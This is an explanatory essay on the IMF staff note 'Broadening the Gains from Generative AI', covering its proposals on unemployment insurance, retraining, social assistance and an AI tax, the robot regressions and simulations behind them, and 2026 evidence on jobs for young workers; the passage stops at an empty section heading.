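# The IMF staff note "Broadening the Gains from Generative AI: The Role of Fiscal Policies" (2024)

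## What the note is, what it asks and what it recommends

Generative AI is software, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, that produces new text, images or code on request. In June 2024 seven economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to its member countries and advises them on economic policy, published a paper on how governments should respond to it through fiscal policy, meaning taxes and public spending. *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2024) argues for stronger support for people who lose their jobs and higher taxes on income from capital, but against a special tax on AI.

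Era Dabla-Norris and Ruud de Mooij, both deputy directors of the IMF's Fiscal Affairs Department, led the work. Their co-authors are Fernanda Brollo, Tibor Hanappi, Daniel Garcia-Macia, Anh Dinh Minh Nguyen and Li Liu. The paper came out on June 17, 2024, as a staff discussion note, a series in which IMF staff publish analysis "to elicit comments and to encourage debate". The views in such a note belong to its authors and do not commit the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. This applies here too, although senior officials were involved. Gita Gopinath, the IMF's First Deputy Managing Director, gave feedback, and Vitor Gaspar authorized distribution. Dabla-Norris (2025) attached the same disclaimer to *AI and Role of Fiscal Policies*, which she presented to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office in January 2025.

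### The worry

Brollo and colleagues expect generative AI to spread much faster than steam, electricity or early computers did. Labor markets have often absorbed new machines over a generation, as older workers retired and fewer young people entered the shrinking trades, but a fast change leaves no time for that. Past automation, which they define as technological advances that replace human labor with machine labor, mostly displaced people in routine jobs. Generative AI can also do the cognitive work of educated office staff, and better robots may still displace manual workers.

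If machines take over enough work, income moves from wages to profits. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest is capital income, which comes from owning assets and includes profits, dividends, interest and capital gains. Rich households receive most capital income, so a falling labor share tends to widen inequality. A few dominant firms may also collect monopoly profits.

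*Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* focuses largely on transition costs, the losses from unemployment, retraining and mismatched skills as workers move between jobs. It does not forecast permanent mass unemployment. AI could raise demand for the work machines cannot do and create new kinds of jobs. Fitzgerald's *Countries need to take 'agile approach' in age of AI, IMF says* cites an earlier estimate that 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 26 percent in low-income ones, including jobs AI would help as well as those it would replace. But many poorer countries have almost no unemployment insurance, because so many of their people work informally.

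### One displaced office worker

A hypothetical worker processes insurance claims for $4,000 a month. Her employer buys software that does the job for $1,000 a month and lets her go. The dollar amounts and tax rates in this example are illustrative.

She now draws unemployment insurance, a temporary payment to people who have lost a job, which governments usually finance from payroll contributions. The replacement ratio is the benefit as a share of the previous wage. Brollo and colleagues start their simulations with a ratio of 50 percent, which gives her $2,000 a month. Her employer's profit rises by $3,000.

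The government now collects less tax and spends more. Suppose the average tax rate (the tax paid on a kind of income divided by the total of that income) is 30 percent on wages and 20 percent on profits. The government used to collect $1,200 a month on her wage. It now collects $600 on the extra profit and pays her $2,000, which leaves it $2,600 a month worse off, before counting any tax the software's seller pays. Part of the tax base (the income, spending or property that a government taxes) has moved from her wage to her employer's profit, which is taxed at a lower rate.

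Now suppose she finds a new job at $3,000. The government collects $900 from her and $600 from the profit, more than it did at the start. So a great deal depends on how long she is out of work and what she earns afterwards, and several policies aim at exactly that:

- **Active labor market policies** are retraining, job-search help and similar programs that move unemployed people into work.
- **Wage insurance** is a temporary subsidy to displaced workers who take a new job at lower pay. It would cover some of the $1,000 a month she has lost.
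- **Social assistance** is cash or other aid to poor households that does not depend on past contributions. It is what remains if her insurance runs out first.

Governments can also influence an employer's decision to buy the software. An automation tax, a special tax on labor-replacing technology, whether robots or AI, would make the purchase more expensive. Ordinary tax law already encourages or discourages the purchase. Economists measure this effect with the marginal effective tax rate, which is the share of the pretax return on an investment that just breaks even that goes to tax, after accounting for depreciation rules and credits. Letting firms deduct the whole price of software in the first year lowers that rate for software and makes more purchases worthwhile.

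### Four questions and the answers in brief

Brollo and colleagues ask four questions. How did social protection soften the effects of earlier waves of automation? How can countries strengthen it for a fast transition to AI? Do tax systems give firms too much reason to automate, and should governments tax automation? And how should governments tax income, especially capital income, if AI concentrates it among a few people?

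The evidence differs a good deal from one question to the next. For the first, the authors ran regressions on industrial robots and benefits in the United States. For the second, and for the tax on automation, they lean on economic theory and a simulated economy. For existing tax incentives and capital income they use tax data from many countries. Their recommendations come out as follows:

- Make unemployment insurance more generous, extend it to the self-employed and people on atypical contracts, let workers carry entitlements between jobs, and consider wage insurance.
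- Expand apprenticeships, training for particular sectors and lifelong learning.
- Strengthen social assistance for people out of work for long periods, using digital systems to reach informal workers in poorer countries.
- Do not introduce a special tax on AI.
- Reconsider corporate tax breaks that favor labor-replacing software and intangible assets, and also tax rules that penalize such investment heavily.
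- Tax capital income more, through stronger corporate income taxes, taxes on excess profits, fuller taxation of capital gains and better enforcement.
- Consider tax credits for low earners or for employers who create jobs.
- Tax the carbon emissions from the electricity that AI servers use.

Nearly all of the note's recommendations extend something governments already do. This is partly a way to manage risk, because a country can widen unemployment insurance without first predicting how powerful AI will become.

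### Preparing for two futures

"Broadening the Gains from Generative AI" asks governments to prepare for both "business as usual" and a highly disruptive scenario, without trying to settle how powerful the technology will become. It cites the economist Anton Korinek, who used the first label in December 2023 for a future in which AI automates a range of cognitive tasks but displaced workers move into jobs that are, on average, more productive. Korinek compared this with scenarios in which AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can perform essentially all economically valuable cognitive tasks. His baseline put AGI 20 years away. By June 2025, about a year after the note appeared, he had cut that to about 10 years in a presentation to a European audience (Korinek 2025).

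Some of the advice stays put across the two futures and some of it changes:

| Policy | Business as usual | Highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Broaden today's systems, which are a solid base in rich countries | Redesign them, with benefits that depend on time out of work and closer ties to retraining |
| Social assistance | Target people whom automation displaces or hurts indirectly | Share the gains more widely through unconditional payments |
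| Tax rules on labor-replacing assets | Rules that hold back investment do the greater harm | Breaks that encourage it do the greater harm |
| Capital income | Tax it more | Tax it more, with greater urgency |
| Special tax on AI | No | Stronger case in theory, but still no, on practical grounds |

The largest change is in the second row. Brollo and colleagues advise against unconditional payments for now, because the damage to jobs is not widespread and existing safety nets in most rich countries protect people at lower cost. They still recommend that governments consider early how to design and deliver such payments. That seems right, because a state that cannot identify and pay its residents before a crisis will struggle to start doing so during one.

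The note doesn't specify when governments should switch between the policies for its two scenarios. Only one measure has a trigger. In one simulated program, unemployment benefits rise once the unemployment rate is more than 1 percentage point above its normal level. The note gives no unemployment or labor-share threshold for unconditional payments or the tax changes, and recommends that governments build the capacity to monitor technological trends. A finance ministry that followed the two-scenario advice would have to set the thresholds itself.

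### Public money for AI

Fiscal policy can also fund AI itself. Brollo and colleagues see general subsidies for AI innovation as a lower priority in rich countries, because corporate investment in AI had grown more than tenfold in a decade and the technology had reached commercial use. They would direct public money to areas where society gains more than a private investor can capture. They name basic research, infrastructure such as electricity grids and digital connections (above all in developing countries), and uses of AI in education, health and government administration. They also suggest an agency modelled on the US National Institutes of Health to track how AI develops, and international research cooperation along the lines of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

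*Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* expresses doubt about going further and steering AI toward tools that help workers instead of replacing them. Three MIT economists, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023), proposed this in *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?* They argued that firms often automate for reasons other than productivity, including that managers can easily justify cutting staff and that machines do not join unions. They said the AI field's ambition to match the full range of human abilities also encourages automation. They also argued that automating well-paid work does not reduce inequality, because displaced professionals then compete with lower-paid workers.

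The alternative they want is AI that lets an electrician diagnose a rare fault or a nurse practitioner handle more cases without a doctor. They point to a study of customer service agents in which AI assistance raised productivity by about 14 percent, and novices reached in three months a level that had taken ten. To encourage such uses they proposed five federal policies:

1. equal tax rates on employing workers and on owning equipment or algorithms;
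2. limits on workplace surveillance;
3. research funding for technology that complements workers;
4. a center of AI expertise inside government;
5. use of that expertise to vet tools for publicly provided education and health care.

Brollo and colleagues call steering AI toward tools that help workers desirable in theory, but think it may exceed what governments can administer, even in rich countries. They would spend the money on retraining and social protection instead. This is in tension with their abstract, which presents fiscal policy as a way to steer the technology. In practice they are also closer to the advocates of steering than they appear, since they too want to revisit tax breaks for automation, build expertise in government and fund AI in schools and hospitals. The two sides disagree about whether an official can tell in advance which tools will help workers.

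Later work by the same three economists gives the doubters some support on that point. In *Building pro-worker AI*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable, and sort technologies into five groups. They class technology that creates new human tasks as clearly pro-worker and automation as clearly not. The other three groups could go either way. For example, an electric cable stripper makes an electrician faster, but the extra output may push down the price of the work. The definition is clear enough, and the economist Joshua Gans was too harsh when he objected, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, that he still did not know what the term meant after reading the paper. But the definition is hard to apply to a grant application, because whether a tool is pro-worker depends on prices and on how employers end up using it.

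### How the authors presented it and what the press took up

The IMF publicized the note with a 13-minute video on the day of publication. De Mooij gave CNBC Africa an interview the next day. Gopinath also discussed the findings with the Washington Post columnist Heather Long, according to a photo caption in IPS's *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of Artificial Intelligence to Humanity* (2024).

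The two lead authors also wrote a blog post, the IMF's *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024). In it they argue that a chatbot could not pay an AI tax, and that "only people can do that". The burden of any tax on a firm does end up with its owners, workers or customers. But the same applies to the corporate and excess-profits taxes they recommend in the post, so this is not an argument against an AI tax in particular. The case against one therefore depends on their other objections, that it could slow investment and would be hard to put into practice. Dabla-Norris was plainer with reporters, and Fitzgerald quotes her as saying that countries can strengthen the tax systems they have "instead of adding on new taxes".

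Press coverage emphasized different parts of the note. RTÉ's *IMF calls for stronger social safety net to 'broaden' gains from AI* led with help for people who lose their jobs. The News International's *IMF raises concerns about rising inequality caused by AI* opened with "profound concerns" and attributed them to the IMF itself, a reading the note's disclaimer is meant to prevent. The Irish Examiner (*Balance effects of AI with profits tax and green levy, says IMF*) and TechRadar (*IMF suggests taxing CO2 emissions caused by AI*) put environmental taxes in their headlines, although the note gives carbon taxation only one sentence in its conclusions and a footnote. Fitzgerald lists a "global minimum wealth tax" among the proposals, but the note actually supports the global minimum tax on corporate profits, which sets a floor of 15 percent for multinational companies.

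## Evidence from earlier automation on benefits and retraining

The case for better unemployment insurance starts with evidence on factory robots. Fernanda Brollo, the note's first-listed author, compared parts of the United States that adopted robots quickly with parts that adopted them slowly, and looked at whether workers fared better in states with higher benefits. *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation* (Brollo 2024) gives the full method, which builds on one that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2020.

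### How the regressions work

Brollo compares commuting zones, which are local labor markets where most people both live and work. Each zone is one observation, measured as the change in its employment or average hourly wage between 2000 and 2007. Brollo chose those years because robots were much scarcer in the 1990s and because the financial crisis changed American benefit rules after 2007.

Robot counts exist by industry and country but not by town, so she estimates each zone's exposure from its mix of industries. As an illustration, suppose carmakers nationwide add 10 robots per thousand workers. A zone with 20 percent of its jobs in car plants then gains 2 robots per thousand workers, and a zone with 2 percent gains 0.2. The measure also adjusts for each industry's growth, since an expanding industry buys more of every kind of machine.

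A simple comparison would still mislead, because an American industry might buy robots when it is already in trouble and its workers' wages would have fallen anyway. Brollo therefore uses an instrumental variable, a second measure that predicts robot adoption but should have no other link to local wages. She chose the spread of robots through the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. The method works only if the industries that automated early in Europe did not also suffer an unrelated shock in America. To make that more plausible, she controls for Chinese imports, the share of routine jobs, manufacturing employment and the makeup of the local population.

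Next she splits the states at the median of benefit generosity in 2000, and estimates roughly this:

change in wages = β × robots + δ × generous + α × (robots × generous) + controls

"Generous" is 1 in states where benefits are above the median and 0 in the rest. The effect of robots is β in the less generous states and β + α in the generous ones, so α shows whether benefits made a difference. For unemployment insurance, generosity is the maximum weekly payment multiplied by the maximum number of weeks. For social assistance, it is the maximum monthly payment to a family of three with no income under Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main American cash program for poor families.

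### What Brollo found

| Outcome | Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Where benefits were generous |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in work | Down about 0.6 percentage points | Same fall |
| Average hourly wage | Down about 0.8 percent | Fall about two-thirds smaller |
| Poverty rate | Up 0.3 percentage points | Rise mostly offset by cash assistance, but not by unemployment insurance |

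These effects are all relative to other zones. Robot numbers rose by about one per thousand workers over the period, so the table's figures also give a rough idea of the total damage, which was modest. If the two groups of states counted equally, an average wage fall of 0.8 percent would mean a fall of about 1.2 percent in the less generous states and 0.4 percent in the generous ones. Someone earning $20 an hour would lose 24 cents an hour in the less generous states and 8 cents in the generous ones.

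The protection for wages appeared mainly among workers without a college degree. Brollo and colleagues suggest that these workers depend more on benefits when they lose a job. They attribute the overall wage result to better job matching, because people with an adequate income can wait for work that suits their skills, or learn new skills, instead of taking the first offer. They were not surprised that employment fell equally in both groups of states, because a temporary benefit is unlikely to change how many people work seven years later.

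### Does the result carry over to AI?

States set their own unemployment benefits, and states with higher benefits probably differ in other ways too. Brollo responds that any such difference could explain the result only if it reduced the wage losses from robots without affecting the job losses. That rules out many alternative explanations, but perhaps not strong unions or a high minimum wage, since both support wages. She also reports that the result holds when she allows each state its own average wage growth. But this adjustment does not account for states where wages respond less to robots for some reason other than benefits.

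She deals better with another worry, that generous benefits could raise the average wage just by leading the least productive workers to give up looking for jobs. Employment didn't fall further in the generous states, as it would have if this had happened.

Better matching remains a guess, because Brollo has only average wages for whole zones and no data on how long displaced people searched, what they learned or how well their next job fitted them. Wages could also hold up because workers with a decent benefit can turn down low offers, which forces employers to pay more for the same job. Of the two, only better matching would also make the economy more productive.

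The regressions also provide very little evidence on whether benefits should last longer. Almost every state capped benefits at about 26 weeks, so nearly all the variation in generosity came from the size of the weekly check, and the results are evidence only for higher benefits. The case for longer benefits has to rest on the time people need to retrain and to look for work in other fields.

Unlike robots, generative AI reaches the work of college graduates, the group for whom benefits made less difference in Brollo's data. American unemployment benefits replace about half of previous pay up to a cap, so a well-paid analyst gets back a much smaller share than a machine operator does. *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang 2024) offers more direct evidence by measuring AI adoption across commuting zones from 2010 to 2021. Zones that adopted more AI had a larger fall in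 the share of people working, with the losses mainly in manufacturing and low-skill services. This looks much like the pattern for robots, but the data end before ChatGPT came out, so they cover an older kind of AI.

### Whom generative AI has affected so far

By 2026 there was some direct evidence of AI's effect on employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used records from the payroll company ADP and found no economy-wide job losses that they could link to AI. But in June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Since November 2022, employment had fallen by about 11 percent in the more exposed group and grown by about 10 percent in the less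 exposed one. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The cause of the gap is still in dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for exposure to rate rises and leave out technology firms. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Their estimates also became more sensitive to the choice of method when they adjusted for each firm's overall hiring.

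The pattern in France is similar but milder. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. Le Monde Informatique, in *IA générative*, put the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

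In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Another of the agency's studies, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), covered the three years to December 2025 and found that employment had generally grown regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. But the Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are finding it increasingly hard to get a new job. These findings are compatible, because employment can keep growing while people who lose exposed jobs stay out of work for longer.

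The American and French results seem solid enough to show that exposed young people are getting fewer jobs, but not how much of this is due to AI. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's effect on total employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they let more of them go. For benefit policy, this is the most important fact about the gap. An insurance clerk who loses her job to software can claim unemployment insurance, but a 23-year-old whom the same company would have hired as a junior clerk usually can't, because he hasn't paid in for long enough. The robot regressions contain no information about people in his position.

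### Who gets benefits, and for how long

Brollo and colleagues list this gap among the faults of existing systems. Minimum contribution rules typically exclude temporary workers and people entering or re-entering the labor market. In most countries, time limits on claims exclude the long-term unemployed. Entitlements often depend on occupation, and workers cannot keep them when they move. Even in advanced economies, only about half of the unemployed receive benefits.

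Most advanced economies also stop paying unemployment benefits within 12 months, often after reducing the amount, and most American states stop at 26 weeks. A displaced bookkeeper who wants to train as a nurse would run out of money well before qualifying. This is the simplest argument for longer benefits, and it doesn't depend on the regressions. The note also proposes covering self-employed people, who particularly need the support. Brollo cites a European estimate that they are three times as likely to fall into poverty as people in conventional jobs.

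Of these proposals, wider coverage best fits the 2026 evidence. But an insurance system that workers pay into is poorly suited to helping people who have never had a job. Young people who can't find a first job probably need training places or hiring incentives for employers more than they need benefits that last longer.

Wage insurance would help the clerk once she has found her lower-paid job. If a scheme covered half of the $1,000 a month she has lost, she would get an extra $500 a month for a limited time. The United States has run a program like this for workers aged 50 and over in industries hit hard by imports. Citing a 2021 study by Hyman and colleagues, Brollo and colleagues say that wage insurance shortens unemployment and suits workers who gain less from training. They give no figures for the size of the effect.

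Wage insurance is also in tension with the note's interpretation of the robot regressions, which is that generous benefits help because they let people hold out for a better job. Wage insurance encourages people to accept a lower-paid job sooner. Each policy can suit different people. A 60-year-old may lose more from a year of searching than from a pay cut, while a 30-year-old has decades to make up the income lost during a longer search. A government that adopts both policies would need to decide who gets which, perhaps by age, as the American program did.

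### Training and schools

In the note's discussion of training, sector-based programs, which prepare people for jobs in a particular industry, have the strongest results. Brollo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Katz and colleagues of American programs in fields such as manufacturing, health care, transportation and information technology. Participants earned 14 to 38 percent more in the year after they finished, and the gains persisted. Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2023) studied workers in Denmark who had lost jobs to offshoring and found that upskilling could help them more than on-the-job training did.

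Singapore gives all adults unconditional grants for training throughout their working lives. Brollo and colleagues favor this approach because people can learn new skills before they lose a job, and because the grants are tied to the worker rather than the employer. But they report no results from it, so the example doesn't prove that the design works.

None of this evidence comes from workers displaced by generative AI. Offshoring is probably the nearest parallel because it can also eliminate a whole occupation, but workers who lose their jobs to offshoring can retrain for a field that isn't moving abroad. AI may affect the new field too. The American programs included information technology, and entry-level computer work is now heavily exposed to AI. Brollo and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they suggest comparing retraining with early retirement for older workers, who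 may struggle to adapt.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes with practice and mentoring. In the 2026 data, employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. This indirectly favors the note's call for apprenticeships over simply expanding classroom courses. But people gain tacit knowledge on the job, which is difficult when employers are offering fewer first jobs in exposed fields.

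Brollo and colleagues put the quality and adaptability of education ahead of spending. Since nobody knows which skills employers will want, they recommend that education systems respond quickly to demand while keeping access fair. Schools could use generative AI to develop critical thinking, analysis and strategy, and students would learn to work alongside AI systems. This advice is sensible but very general, and no test of any particular curriculum supports it. They cite evidence from Germany that the spread of robots led more young people to choose university over vocational training. That was a good response to robots, but it may be a poor one to software that handles textbook knowledge well.

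### Targeted aid or a payment to everyone

For people who exhaust their unemployment insurance or never qualify for it, Brollo and colleagues consider schemes ranging from a guaranteed minimum income, which tops up poor households and shrinks as their earnings rise, to an unconditional payment to everyone. They prefer targeted schemes for now, and would tie some aid to job-search help or training.

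The poverty result partly supports them. In Brollo's data, targeted cash for poor families offset most of the extra poverty from robots, while unemployment insurance did not. American payroll data from June 2026 still supported their main reason for waiting, which is that the damage to jobs is not widespread. But they also note that a universal payment would by design reach higher earners whom AI may hurt. Means-tested aid would miss many of these people until they had lost most of their income, and a laid-off analyst with a mortgage and a working spouse might never qualify.

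### Where most work is informal

Much of this advice depends on the government knowing who has a job. Unemployment insurance requires a record of contributions, a past wage to calculate the benefit from, and proof that the job has ended. Street vendors and day laborers paid in cash have none of these, so the jobless in most emerging and developing economies depend mainly on social assistance.

AI may displace fewer workers in poorer countries, which have a smaller share of high-skill office jobs. But Brollo and colleagues point out that households there have little in savings and poor access to credit, so each dollar of unemployment insurance could do more good than in a rich country. Yet these countries are often the least able to run such insurance. More of their young people are also out of work, education and training, which makes it harder to move them into new occupations.

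Digital payment and identification systems can extend cash aid to informal workers quickly. But a government with poor income data cannot easily tell who needs help, so it must choose between reaching nearly everyone and keeping the cost down. Egana-delSol, in a background paper for the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025*, proposes using AI tools to deliver social protection while also bringing more jobs into the formal economy. Formalization takes far longer than launching a payment app, but unemployment insurance cannot cover most workers without it. Support for displaced workers may also help, since Brollo and colleagues argue that income and retraining can keep people who lose their jobs to automation out of informal work.

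## Theory and simulation on benefit design and a tax on AI

Brollo and colleagues simulate how a new kind of unemployment benefit would perform and what a tax on AI would do to jobs and wages, because data on factory robots cannot show either.

### The simulated economy

The model extends one that the economists Ravn and Sterk published in 2021. It has two sectors of equal weight, and each uses labor, ordinary capital such as buildings, and automated capital, which can do people's work. The sectors start out identical, but automated capital improves in only one of them. Human and machine work combine like this:

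work done = [s^(1/η) × n^((η−1)/η) + (1−s)^(1/η) × (A × m)^((η−1)/η)]^(η/(η−1))

Here n is labor, m is automated capital, A is the productivity of that capital, and s (0.99) is the weight on labor. The key parameter, η, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap people for machines. Brollo and colleagues set it at 2.5, so if machine work becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to human work, firms use about 30 percent more of it for each hour of human work. Elsewhere in the note they cite an estimate of 1.7 for software, which would give about 20 percent, so the model may overstate how readily firms replace office staff.

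Finding work takes time in this economy. Firms pay to keep vacancies open, and hiring people with the wrong skills costs them extra. In normal times 7 percent of workers are unemployed, and a job seeker has a 45 percent chance of finding work each quarter. Workers can't fully insure themselves against losing a job, so when the risk of layoffs rises, those still employed save more and spend less, which makes a slump worse.

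In the baseline, automated capital becomes four times as productive by 2030 as it was at the start. Employment in the affected sector falls by 20 percent. After about 15 years the economy stabilizes with wages about 15 percent higher, because output per worker has risen. During the transition, unemployment rises and people without jobs cut their consumption sharply. Unemployment later falls below its starting level, because the other sector's growing demand for labor more than makes up for the lost jobs.

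The 20 percent figure comes from a McKinsey projection that automation could replace 20 to 30 percent of the time people spend on work activities by 2030. That projection includes time saved within jobs as well as jobs lost, while the model includes only lost jobs. This makes the baseline harsh in one respect, but it is mild in another because half the economy never automates and displaced workers can always move there. If software took over office work while better robots took over manual work, a possibility the note raises, wages might not rise.

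Brollo and colleagues also simulated a shock about half as large. Output rose by about 17 percent, the labor share fell by 5 percentage points, and the transition was less severe but still costly. They report no simulation in which both sectors automate. The outside forecasts they cite range from a GDP gain of 1 to 2 percent over ten years (Acemoglu) to a doubling of output in 15 years (Korinek).

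### Two ways to raise benefits

Both simulated benefit schemes start from a replacement ratio of 50 percent. One raises the ratio permanently by 1 percentage point. The other raises it temporarily when unemployment is more than 1 percentage point above normal. The increase is 0.6 times the previous quarter's gap.

Suppose unemployment rises from 7 to 10 percent. The 3-point increase times 0.6 is 1.8, so the benefit goes from 50 to 51.8 percent of previous earnings. An insurance clerk who used to earn $4,000 a month would get $2,072 instead of $2,000. Under the permanent scheme, she would get $2,040.

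The note's annex lists this parameter as 0.4, not 0.6, and Brollo and colleagues don't explain the difference. At 0.4 the clerk would get $2,048. The lower value also raises the gap above which the temporary scheme is more generous, from about 1.7 points to 2.5.

Both schemes soften the fall in what unemployed people can spend, but the temporary one produces higher overall welfare. The permanent increase keeps unemployment higher after the transition ends, and workers keep paying for it through taxes on their wages. Brollo and colleagues attribute the extra unemployment to people searching less for jobs, but their published equations contain no term for search effort, so the effect in the model probably comes through pay. A higher benefit strengthens workers' position in wage bargaining, and firms then open fewer vacancies.

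The ranking is plausible, but it compares two small examples rather than searching for the best benefit. It also fits the robot regressions less well than the note suggests, because those compared states with lasting differences in generosity, not states that raised benefits temporarily. The simulation does not test how long benefits should last, because people in the model draw them for as long as they are out of work and there is no 26-week limit to extend.

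The simulation probably makes generous benefits look worse than they are, because the simulated government must balance its budget every quarter and so raises taxes on wages just when unemployment peaks. Most rich countries would borrow instead.

### Retraining and poorer countries

In the simulation, adding retraining to the temporary benefit reduces the surge in unemployment, limits the fall in wages and moves workers into the growing sector sooner. But the model assumes that spending on training lowers the extra cost firms face when they take on new workers, so the simulation shows only how much retraining helps if it works. Evidence on whether it works has to come from the training studies.

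For emerging and developing economies, Brollo and colleagues assume a smaller and slower shock, but also a government with less money and capacity. They compare a larger response that starts two and a half years after the shock with a smaller one in which training starts only after five years. Averaged over 15 years, the larger and faster response does much more to limit unemployment and protect consumption. Since the two responses differ in both size and speed, a finance ministry can't use the comparison to decide which to improve first.

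### The theory on taxing machines

The classic argument against an automation tax is production efficiency. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax people's income or spending and leave firms to produce in the cheapest way. A tax that kept the insurance clerk in her job would waste the $3,000 a month that the software saves. The government would do better to let the insurer buy the software, and then tax the profit and support the clerk. On this view, all investments should face the same marginal effective tax rate, with no special tax on robots or AI.

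The case against a special tax on automation assumes conditions that fail in practice, such as displaced workers finding new work quickly. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) studied a model in which they don't, and a robot tax can then do good by stopping the automation with the smallest gains. Suppose the claims software costs $3,900 a month, only $100 less than the clerk, who may spend half a year without work if the insurer replaces her. A 3 percent tax would raise the price to $4,017 and save her job. If the software cost $1,000, the tax would add $30 and the insurer would still replace her, as it should, because it would save far more than she would lose. Even in this model, according to Brollo and colleagues, the special tax is needed only if the government can't adjust its general taxes. Otherwise it can get the same result by taxing capital more heavily relative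 to labor.

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi (2024) add that many displaced workers cannot borrow to get through a long job search or retraining, and that employers ignore this hardship when they automate. This justifies slowing automation during the transition but not in the long run.

Other research concerns wage inequality. A government with no better way to redistribute can narrow the pre-tax wage gap by taxing machines that depress some workers' wages. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) and Costinot and Werning (2023) both study this approach. Costinot and Werning put the best tax at between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's price. That is far below a rate that would stop automation, although the best rate is higher for more disruptive technologies.

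Uwe Thuemmel (2023) shows that subsidizing robots may even be better than taxing them. Robots mostly replace middle-skilled workers in routine jobs, so a robot tax raises these workers' wages. This narrows the gap between them and higher-paid workers but widens the gap between them and lower-paid workers, and the best policy depends on which gap matters more. Generative AI affects a wider mix of jobs, and Brollo and colleagues reasonably conclude that the inequality argument for taxing it is ambiguous. They test the stronger argument, which is that changing jobs is slow and costly.

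### An automation tax in the model

In this simulation, the government pays for unemployment benefits during the transition with a temporary tax on automated capital instead of a temporary tax on wages. The tax makes machines more expensive, so firms replace fewer workers and unemployment rises less. Productivity also grows more slowly, so average wages over the 15 years are lower.

Which effect is larger depends on how costly it is for workers to change jobs. The automation tax makes society better off than the wage tax would if these costs are large, but worse off if they are modest. In the most costly case, the automation tax is better even for a government that attaches no value to redistribution. Dabla-Norris presented the same finding in January 2025 and said the gain arises because firms ignore the costs that layoffs impose on others and because the tax moves income from owners of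 capital to workers.

The simulation compares the automation tax only with a tax on wages, which itself discourages work and hiring at a time of high unemployment. Brollo and colleagues do not compare the automation tax with the higher taxes on capital income that they recommend, or say how large the costs of changing jobs must be for it to be worthwhile. The simulation therefore supports a temporary automation tax over a payroll tax in a severe disruption, but it does not show whether a government with other options should adopt one.

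### The practical objections

Brollo and colleagues reject a tax on AI mainly on practical grounds. A tax office would have to identify which technologies displace labor, but tax codes classify assets by features such as useful life rather than by their effect on jobs. If similar assets face different rates, firms will relabel them to get the lower rate. AI can also run almost anywhere, so companies could avoid the tax by moving their AI abroad or producing it there.

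The first objection is decisive against a tax that applies only to AI that replaces jobs, because an inspector could not tell from an invoice how the buyer will use the software. One insurer may use a chatbot to replace its clerks, while another buys the same chatbot to help its clerks settle more claims.

But a government could drop that distinction and tax all AI. Relocation would then be a problem mainly for taxes on data centers. A tax on the customer works wherever the servers are, and many countries already charge value-added tax on foreign digital services this way. Relabeling would still be a problem, since sellers can bundle AI into ordinary software. Companies would probably avoid some of the tax, but they also avoid some corporate income tax, which the note recommends strengthening.

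The economic objection applies to a broad tax instead, because the tax also falls on AI that makes workers more productive. Exempting businesses would fix that, and *Future tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) makes a similar distinction between AI services for final users and AI that firms use in production. But the exemption would not change the insurer's decision about its clerks, so the taxes that are easiest to defend on efficiency grounds do little to protect jobs.

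The note proposes adjusting existing tax breaks instead of introducing a new tax. It also mentions regulation, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that employers notify workers before introducing "high-risk" AI systems.

A tax on layoffs is another option, since each layoff costs the benefit system money that the employer doesn't pay. Brollo and colleagues object that such taxes can also affect hiring and reduce productivity. A layoff tax would not address the drop in hiring behind the employment gap for young Americans, and might make it worse.

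### Carbon

The note recommends only one AI-related levy, a carbon tax on the electricity that AI servers use, and this tax would not require a definition of AI. The amount of electricity could be significant. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centers will account for 3 percent of the world's electricity use by 2030.

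Brollo and colleagues oppose a special tax on AI, but they allow in a footnote that where no carbon tax exists, a tax on AI or on the energy it uses is a crude and less efficient substitute. A carbon tax would do almost nothing to protect jobs, though, because a data center that runs on nuclear or solar power would pay little or nothing no matter how many clerks its software replaced.

### Chips, computing power and tokens

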